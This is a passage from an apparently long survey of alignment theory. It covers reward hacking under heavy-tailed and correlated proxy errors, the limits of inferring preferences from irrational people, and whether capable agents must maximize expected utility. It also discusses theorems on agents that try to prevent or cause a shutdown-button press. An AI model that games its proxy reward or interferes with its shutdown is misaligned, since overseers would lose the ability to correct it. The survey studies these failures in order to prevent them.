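*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this hope depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The paper models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

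Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. The base policy then produces an error above a million once in $10^{12}$ outputs. A new policy that does so once in 1,000 outputs raises the average proxy reward by at least 1,000. Ignoring a small correction for the other outputs, its KL divergence is

$$0.001 \times \ln \frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02$$

With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, the same shift has a divergence of

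$$0.001 \times \ln \frac{0.001}{e^{-1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 1{,}000$$

When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can diverge even less by producing larger errors less often. A policy that produces an error above a billion once in a million outputs gains at least as much proxy reward at a divergence of only about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small divergence. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, such policies are hardly more useful than the base model.

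They also prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, with variance 1 for utility and 4 for error. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the optimal policy has an average utility of $1/\beta$ and an average error of $4/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, these are 2 and 8. Most of the improvement in the proxy is error, but true utility keeps rising as developers relax the penalty.

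Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light tails, but it holds only for tails thinner than an exponential. Suppose the error has the tail $e^{-t}$ and utility has the thinner tail $e^{-2t}$. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit, while average utility only rises from 0.5 to 1. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, no optimal policy exists.

Independence matters as well. Kwa and colleagues imagine an error that averages zero at every level of utility but varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. An agent that accepts only outputs above a very high proxy score will then pick mostly outputs from that range. (They give the limit of average utility as 0. It should be 1, because slightly better outputs need slightly less luck to pass, but either way utility stops improving.)

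To check that the KL penalty wasn't responsible for these results, they also modelled optimization as selecting outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. Heavy-tailed errors again left true utility no better than the base policy's, and sufficiently thin-tailed errors let it grow without limit. The role of the tails is therefore robust to this change in the model of optimization, although both results assume that the errors are independent.

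Developers can partly check the tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments) with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on Llama's text, but were ambiguous for Starling on random strings.

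They then searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of about 13. A policy with the same divergence that produced only roughly the best two in a million outputs should gain far more.

These measurements cover the reward, not its error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. Any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A safer option is to cap the reward, which removes heavy tails by design but can distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades stocks under a capped reward has no reason to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

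Independence is harder to check because one must know the true utility of high-scoring outputs. Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. Their reward models seemed light-tailed, but other researchers had found that true performance eventually falls under heavy optimization, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

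Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have since dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They suggest penalizing the gradient instead, which measures how steeply the expected proxy reward changes with the model's parameters. Their reasoning is that hacks tend to be narrow peaks in the proxy reward. In their experiments, penalizing the gradient worked better than a KL penalty, including on mathematics problems that another language model graded.

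Ackermann and colleagues' proof assumes that actions vary continuously, that the policy adds normally distributed noise to them, and that similar actions have similar true rewards. A developer can measure the gradient but would struggle to check the last assumption for text, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover proxies that are wrong over a broad, flat region.

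### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically, treating each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its return increases fastest. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy's point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face.

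Suppose a robot's policy consists of two probabilities, $x$ of sweeping the floor and $y$ of polishing a table. The proxy reward is $x + 0.5y$, but polishing slightly damages the table, so the true reward is $x - 0.2y$. Training starts at $x = y = 0.5$, where the true reward is 0.4. The policy then moves in a straight line to $x = 1$, $y = 0.75$, where the true reward is 0.85. From there only $y$ can increase, and by $y = 1$ the true reward has fallen to 0.8.

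The angle between the two reward directions is about 38 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer who has an upper bound $\theta$ on this angle can avoid any fall in the true reward by stopping early enough. In this example, the developer stops when the rate at which the proxy return increases per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times its initial value. With a bound of 38 degrees, the threshold is about 62 percent of the initial rate. The rate drops to 45 percent on the second leg, so the developer stops before the robot does more polishing.

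The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the bound. If polishing were actually worth $0.3y$, stopping would miss a gain of 0.075. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points from small simulated environments. Early stopping prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ really is an upper bound on the angle. If a developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 34 percent and the robot would keep polishing, as it would without the rule. The proof that this is the best place to stop also assumes that the proxy return rises ever more slowly during training. This assumption matters less because, without it, the agent may stop at a worse point but the true reward still never falls.

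Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. This is possible in principle, but an estimate can be too low, which would make the method unsafe. The method also needs visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Another approach changes the definition of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy and calls a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then means optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy. Small reversals between two good policies no longer count as hacking.

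In their example, a system controls traffic. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. A policy that optimizes speed hacks the proxy if it makes commutes longer than typical human driving does.

They propose a penalty based on $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), a measure of how far a policy's visit frequencies have moved from those of the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

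$$r P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

where $P$ is the new policy's average proxy reward. Suppose $P = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$. With $r = 0.8$ the bound guarantees an improvement of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. With $r = 0.6$ it is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

This penalty is much harsher than KL on outcomes that the base policy almost never produces. The shift in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a $\chi^2$ of about a million. No policy can raise the average of a reward or an error by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee therefore doesn't need light tails, but it does need a finite standard deviation, which an error with the tail $1/t^2$ lacks.

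It also needs the right value of $r$. A developer could estimate $r$ by having people judge the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In each of their five test environments, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. This is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm, but the bound holds only if $r$ is the actual correlation, and a value that performs well may differ from it.

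The remaining condition is that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. A correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour gives no evidence about other behaviour, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Some policies trained with the original penalty broke this condition. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little training of the network that estimates how much visit frequencies have changed, and training it for longer reduced the problem. They found no violations in two environments, but caution that the network may have missed rare ones. They also excluded trajectories that broke the condition when they calculated worst-case returns. Their method did better than the original penalty on these returns, but the comparison doesn't cover the behaviour for which there is no guarantee.

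### Errors in a model of the world

An agent with the right reward can still choose a bad policy if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to this case. A world model is exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same return.

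Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't work when the world model changes, because it requires both rewards to share the same visit counts, which depend on the world model. The new proof considers small changes to a policy. Unless the two returns rise and fall together everywhere, some small change raises one and lowers the other. This argument also proves the original theorem about rewards, so shared visit counts seem to have been a tractability assumption. The two proofs aren't fully independent, since the new one uses a lemma from Skalse and colleagues and both assume finitely many states and actions.

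The exception for finite sets does not apply here. The 2026 paper describes a task with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The third always comes between the other two, however the states change, so every world model ranks the three correctly. This task therefore has no imperfect but unexploitable model of the interesting kind, but that is harmless because no model can mislead the agent. Whether any simple conditions guarantee such a model on other finite sets is an open question.

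There is a guarantee for agents that don't plan far ahead, if one ignores small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action (measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). No pair of policies is then reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both returns as long as the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

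$$H = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A developer can choose the horizon and the tolerance, but $\delta$ is the worst error over every state and action, including those for which she has no data.

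## Inferring preferences from people who are not rational

Developers can also get a proxy reward by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The inferred reward needs to match what the person really wanted if developers want the machine to do better than the person or to act in unfamiliar situations, but not if they only want it to copy an expert.

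People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, so every IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences. How much IRL can recover depends largely on that assumption.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. The person's policy is then

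$$\pi = p(R)$$

Even an algorithm that knows the policy $\pi$ and the environment perfectly still has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. In the first of two steps, Armstrong and Mindermann show that $R$ could be anything. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$, so the pair fits the behaviour exactly.

Their poker example is less artificial. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both goals explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

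An algorithm that knows nothing about the planner can do little to limit the damage. If tea and coffee each have a reward between −1 and 1, serving the wrong one can give the person 2 less reward than serving the right one. Tossing a coin to choose reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

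IRL has other ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward leaves preferences unchanged, and observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. When the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because a strange enough planner can explain the behaviour in all of them.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann next argue that a preference for simplicity, which scientists normally use to choose among explanations of the same data, doesn't pick out the true split between planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a split by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

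Applying a planner to its reward function gives back the policy, which takes only a few extra lines of code. No split can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd splits are hardly more complex than the policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
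- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and the reward function in the previous split is reversed.

If a person's true reward function is $R$ and their planner has ordinary human biases, their behaviour also fits the reward function $-R$ with a planner that has the same biases but pursues the opposite of its reward. This second description adds little more than two minus signs to the first, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

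Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the conversions between splits are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true split is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that a full account of human bias contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the absurd splits are among the simplest, and the reversed one is about as simple as the true one.

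The choice of complexity measure seems to be a tractability assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch similar results for measures that include running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each absurd split has one very simple part. However, the argument does need the assumption that the planner could be any function.

### One choice, several rewards

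Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. Under a softmax choice rule with rationality $\beta$ (the inverse of temperature), the probability of tea is

$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_{\text{tea}} - R_{\text{coffee}})}}$$

Solving for the difference in reward gives

$$R_{\text{tea}} - R_{\text{coffee}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}$$

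If $\beta$ is 1, tea is better by about 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the person chooses more carelessly, and the same 73 percent implies that tea is better by about 2. If $\beta$ is −1, the person tends to pick what they like less, and tea is *worse* by about 1. Observing a thousand more choices would make the 73 percent more precise but would not show which $\beta$ is right.

Assuming that $\beta$ is positive is enough to show that the person prefers tea. A robot that only has to choose a drink needs to know nothing more. But if making tea inconveniences the robot's owner by 1.5 more than making coffee, in the same units, the robot should make tea if $\beta$ is 0.5 and coffee if it is 1.

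### What three standard models recover

Most IRL algorithms fix the planner in advance, using one of three models. The optimality model assumes that the person always takes a best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes that the person chooses by applying the softmax rule to the value of each action, where that value is calculated as if they will behave optimally afterwards. Maximum causal entropy assumes that the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which favours plans that a single slip won't ruin. Such a traveller might take a slow direct train instead of a faster route with tight connections.

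*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors these models tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also covers how much ambiguity remains when the model is right. The table gives the papers' main results for an algorithm that knows the person's policy perfectly and uses the reward in the same environment.

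| Model | What a correct model recovers | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The best policies, if the person sometimes takes every best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | The ranking of all policies | A wrong (positive) $\beta$ | Any, if the person might take any action but takes the best ones most often |
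| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on the bonus | A class with no simple description |

The optimality model is fragile because it assumes that every action a person takes is a best action. For the tea drinker, the 27 percent of cups that are coffee would then imply that the two drinks are equally good. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks tea above coffee even if the person's mistakes don't follow a softmax curve.

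Skalse and Abate expect other models to tolerate a wrong scale too. They consider continuous models, in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. If multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changed behaviour, any two reward functions would have to produce the same behaviour, because shrinking both towards zero would make their behaviours converge without changing either one. The model would then be useless for inference. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to scale, and an error in a parameter such as $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward.

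The remaining ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the reward in a different environment. Under the Boltzmann model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the original environment if they differ only in when rewards arrive (with compensation for discounting) or in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Either difference can affect behaviour in another environment.

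*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the second difference with a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to move right goes straight right or along one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both. If the ground dries out and the robot always goes straight, trying to go right is still worth 1 under the first but −1 under the second.

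### Small mistakes with large effects

In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of how actions change the environment, removes the guarantee of recovering the exact best policies. In 2024 they proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had earlier supposed that it would.

The distance between two reward functions ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are roughly unrelated. For all three standard models of behavior, any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 (unless actions have no effect on what happens next). The same is true of any error in the model of the environment.

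A courier can drive directly to a customer, for a reward of 0.5, or take a detour worth 0 on the first leg and 1 on the second. Her discount rate is 0.95, so the detour is worth 0.95 to her, and under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ she takes it 61 percent of the time. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.9 can fit this behaviour with rewards of 18.95 for the first leg and −20 for the second, since $18.95 - 0.9 \times 20 = 0.95$. With the true discount rate, these rewards make the detour worth $18.95 - 0.95 \times 20 = -0.05$, so the direct route looks better.

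The example also shows that the worst case requires an extreme reward. The order reverses only if the inferred reward for the second leg is below −9. If the algorithm had assumed 0.949, that reward would have to be below −450. A developer could rule out such extreme rewards, but doing so gives less protection when the person's preference is weak. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Their theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee and don't show how large the error usually is.

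A robot that keeps the wrong discount rate may also choose correctly. Under the Boltzmann model, the best action according to the inferred reward and the *assumed* discount rate is always the one the person takes most often, so in the example the robot would take the detour. The errors in the reward and the discount rate cancel, but the robot only repeats what the person usually does, which it could have done without inferring a reward. The mistake matters when someone corrects the discount rate or changes the environment.

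Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong. If a person picks tea 50.5 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the inferred reward for tea is 0.02 higher than for the alternative. At 49.5 percent, it is 0.02 lower. With 100 observed cups, chance alone typically shifts the share by about 5 percentage points, so an algorithm could easily get the order wrong. At 73 percent, the gap is about 1, and a one-point error changes it by only about 0.05.

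Getting the order wrong here leaves the person only 0.02 worse off, but the distance measure ignores scale and treats the error as a complete reversal. The theorem therefore sounds worse than it is if $\beta$ is 1. But if the person chooses almost at random out of carelessness, with a $\beta$ of 0.001, then a choice probability of 50.5 percent implies a gap of 20.

### Learning how people err

Researchers have tried to replace the standard models with more accurate ones. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, where people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate also describe a 2021 study in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models of bias from psychology. Wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate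 models reduced those errors. This suggests that the error can shrink gradually in practice, even though no theorem guarantees it.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. The impossibility result does not rule out such methods, because they add an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used. One is that the planner is close to noisily rational. The other is that the algorithm can first study the planner on tasks where the reward is known. The second assumption is useful only if people make the same kinds of mistakes on other tasks.

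False beliefs are a more tractable kind of error. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short clips of a robot's behaviour. They score a clip by the rewards in it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. An algorithm that assumes the person understands the grid would infer that they value the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's model can attribute the preference to a mistake in $V$ instead. It can separate $V$ from the rewards because $V$ depends only on where a clip ends, so a preference between clips with the same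 ending has to come from the rewards.

They prove that this recovers a reward function with the right preferences under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents what the person wants in the long run. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. The starting point must also eventually stop mattering in the imagined future. The person can be wrong about the world but has to choose consistently with their own goals, so the result doesn't cover someone who gives in to temptation.

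Work from 2025 and 2026 varies other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to learn people's errors assume a fixed policy, and studies people who are still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's rewards to its beliefs about the world, and examines which actions in new situations are consistent with everything observed so far. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward transfers to new ones, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. Observing several environments therefore removes some of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe, but an algorithm still needs a model of the planner to interpret the behaviour.

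*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more optimistic result about errors in the model. It assumes that in every environment, a person who errs still behaves as the model predicts for some reward function close to their own. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. A wrong $\beta$ again only rescales the reward. The result does not cover people whose choices are never random, because the randomness reveals how strong their preferences are.

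The 2026 paper's optimistic result is compatible with the negative results of Skalse and Abate, who prove that the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models guarantee a small error exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. The 2026 paper assumes this condition, so whether its result applies depends on whether human mistakes are of this kind.

### How modest the assumptions are

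One could read all this as a success for IRL. Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on allowing every possible planner, including ones that pursue the opposite of what a person wants, and nobody seriously believes people are like that. If an algorithm can assume that people take the best action more often than any other, it can identify the best policies without knowing the exact pattern of their mistakes.

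But this assumption fails in the cases where people most need help. Suppose someone on a diet eats cake on 73 percent of evenings, although by their own standards salad would be better. The Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ implies that they prefer cake by about 1. The correct answer may be that salad is better by 1, which is what a $\beta$ of −1 would give. For this choice the anti-rational planner is no longer absurd, and observing more evenings won't help. (The off-switch game has a similar weakness, since the robot's reason to defer depends on how the human errs.)

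*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an algorithm with the wrong model of behaviour still arrives at a well-defined reward. That reward may not be the person's own, and the output may give no sign of the error.

The dieter might also throw the cake away in the morning, but this settles what the dieter prefers only if we assume that what people do in the morning reflects their preferences better than what they do at night. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they are partly about what counts as a mistake and we cannot get them from observation alone. People often agree when someone else is being irrational, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that humans share many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a small set that is enough to infer preferences.

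Looking inside the person's head might help too. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names.

The impossibility result therefore does not apply to a robot that only has to choose what people usually choose, or to one whose users make mostly random mistakes. It remains a problem for a robot that is supposed to correct people's systematic mistakes, because its designers have to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake before the data can show what people want.

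## Whether capable agents must maximize expected utility

People make mistakes when they choose, but theorists usually assume that the machines learning from them maximize expected utility. If this were only a tractability assumption, results that rely on it should hold without it. Some do, including Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem and the simplest case of the off-switch game. But the theorems about shutdown seem to depend on one part of the assumption, called completeness.

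### The axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms about lotteries. A lottery is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
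- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance $p$ of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent that satisfies all four has a utility function $u$ such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when $\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$.

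The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome, such as owning a flat by the sea, is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and otherwise the worst. If completeness fails, there may be no such $p$. A buyer might choose the lottery whenever $p$ is above 0.7, choose the flat whenever it is below 0.4, and in between neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent.

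The theorem does not imply that capable agents satisfy its axioms, or that agents lose anything by violating them. It also doesn't restrict what the utility function rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any policy maximizes a reward for following that policy.

### The coherence argument

Alignment theorists have often used a coherence argument to try to extend the theorem to real agents. An agent that violates the axioms will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Such losses are mistakes by the agent's own standards, so training, competition and reflection should all tend to remove them. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore behave as if they maximize expected utility, and many theorists add that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

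The losses usually take the form of a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) gives the standard example in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to get back A, which it could have kept for free. An ordinary sequence of decisions could have the same structure without anyone cheating the agent.

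The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite for this argument do not support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

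That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems and rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and the one for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument". The case that capable agents must maximize expected utility therefore depends heavily on whether there is a good money-pump argument for completeness.

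### A buyer who cannot decide

A buyer has no preference between a house in the hills (A) and a flat by the sea (B). If she were indifferent between them, taking £1,000 away from either option would make her prefer the other. She prefers A to the same house with £1,000 less in her bank account (A-minus), but she has no preference between A-minus and B, so her preferences are incomplete.

Training data for language models usually don't show when a person finds two answers incomparable, because developers make people pick one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look imperfectly rational to a machine, since she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow.

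Suppose the buyer owns the house. Someone offers to swap it for the flat, and she has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. The same person then offers to swap back if she pays £1,000. She has no preference against this either, but if she accepts, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A. If she decides on each offer by tossing a coin, she has a one in four chance of accepting both.

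Her preferences permit this loss but do not force it. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents it, which is to never choose an option worse than one already turned down. The buyer turned down A when she took the flat, and A-minus is worse than A, so under this rule she keeps the flat.

Following the rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A, and the rule then forbids B and makes her take C, which she likes less than B. The rule forbids B only if B is worse than A. Since C is worse than B, it is also worse than A. Everything on offer after A was therefore worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

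Gustafsson replied to Thornley. He argues that once the buyer has the flat, she has no reason to rule out A-minus, because the house without the £1,000 loss is no longer available and A-minus is no worse than any option that remains. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational options at any point depend only on what the agent can still reach. He also notes that Thornley's rule is not new. Gustafsson's book discusses and rejects it as the "Conservative Approach" to resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan.

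The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions the principle. An agent that remembers its earlier choices can refuse the trade that would complete the pump. Gustafsson could answer that this refusal is irrational, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what capable agents will do. If refusing such trades prevents losses, training could teach an agent to refuse them, whether or not philosophers accept the reasons for doing so.

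The rule has drawbacks. The agent has to keep track of what it has turned down, and almost every action means turning down many alternatives. If it fails to foresee an offer, it may reach a point where every option is worse than one it rejected. The rule can also hide the gap in the buyer's preferences. After giving up the house for the flat, she refuses A-minus, just as she would if she ranked the flat at least as high as the house.

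Critics of Thornley similarly argue that an agent with one gap barely differs from an expected-utility maximizer. He agrees, but replies that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. Critics also point out that he has merely exchanged completeness for assumptions about foresight and following a rule, which he accepts. He also grants that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it well, might get something close to an expected-utility maximizer. But he denies that an agent deliberately built with gaps would be under pressure to fill them.

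One critic tried to show that an agent with incomplete preferences would be under pressure to complete them. Suppose the buyer can either keep the house or move on to a second choice, between the flat and the house plus £1,000. If she tosses a coin each time, she ends up with the house alone half the time and with each of the other options a quarter of the time. The critic argues that she should pay to complete her preferences in advance, because then she would never settle for the house alone. But she can avoid that outcome more cheaply, and without forming a preference between the flat and the house, by always moving on and then taking the flat with probability 1/4. Her chance of getting the flat is the same as before, and she gets the extra £1,000 whenever she would have had the house alone.

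### Completeness and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. According to the first theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

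The proof does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad lists the six assumptions it does use:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- A higher chance of a better lottery is better.
- Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference.
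- The agent predicts its own later choices and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button.

The last assumption means that the agent's future after a press is equally good however the press came about, and the same is true of its future without a press. The agent therefore only has to compare chances, and a 90 percent chance of the future it prefers is better than a 50 percent chance. The theorem doesn't assume continuity, and its conditions on mixing lotteries are weaker than independence, so full expected-utility maximization looks like a tractability assumption here.

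Completeness matters for the second theorem, which holds that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent would get a whole-number task score from 1 to 10 if it kept running, and it prefers higher scores. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between shutting down and a score of 5, it must prefer shutting down to a 4 and prefer a 6 to shutting down. It therefore has a reason to interfere with the button for nine of the ten scores. Utility indifference deals with this by adjusting the reward for shutdown to match each score. An agent with incomplete preferences needs no adjustment, because it can lack a preference between shutdown and any of the ten scores while still preferring a 10 to a 9.

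### Preferences only between lives of the same length

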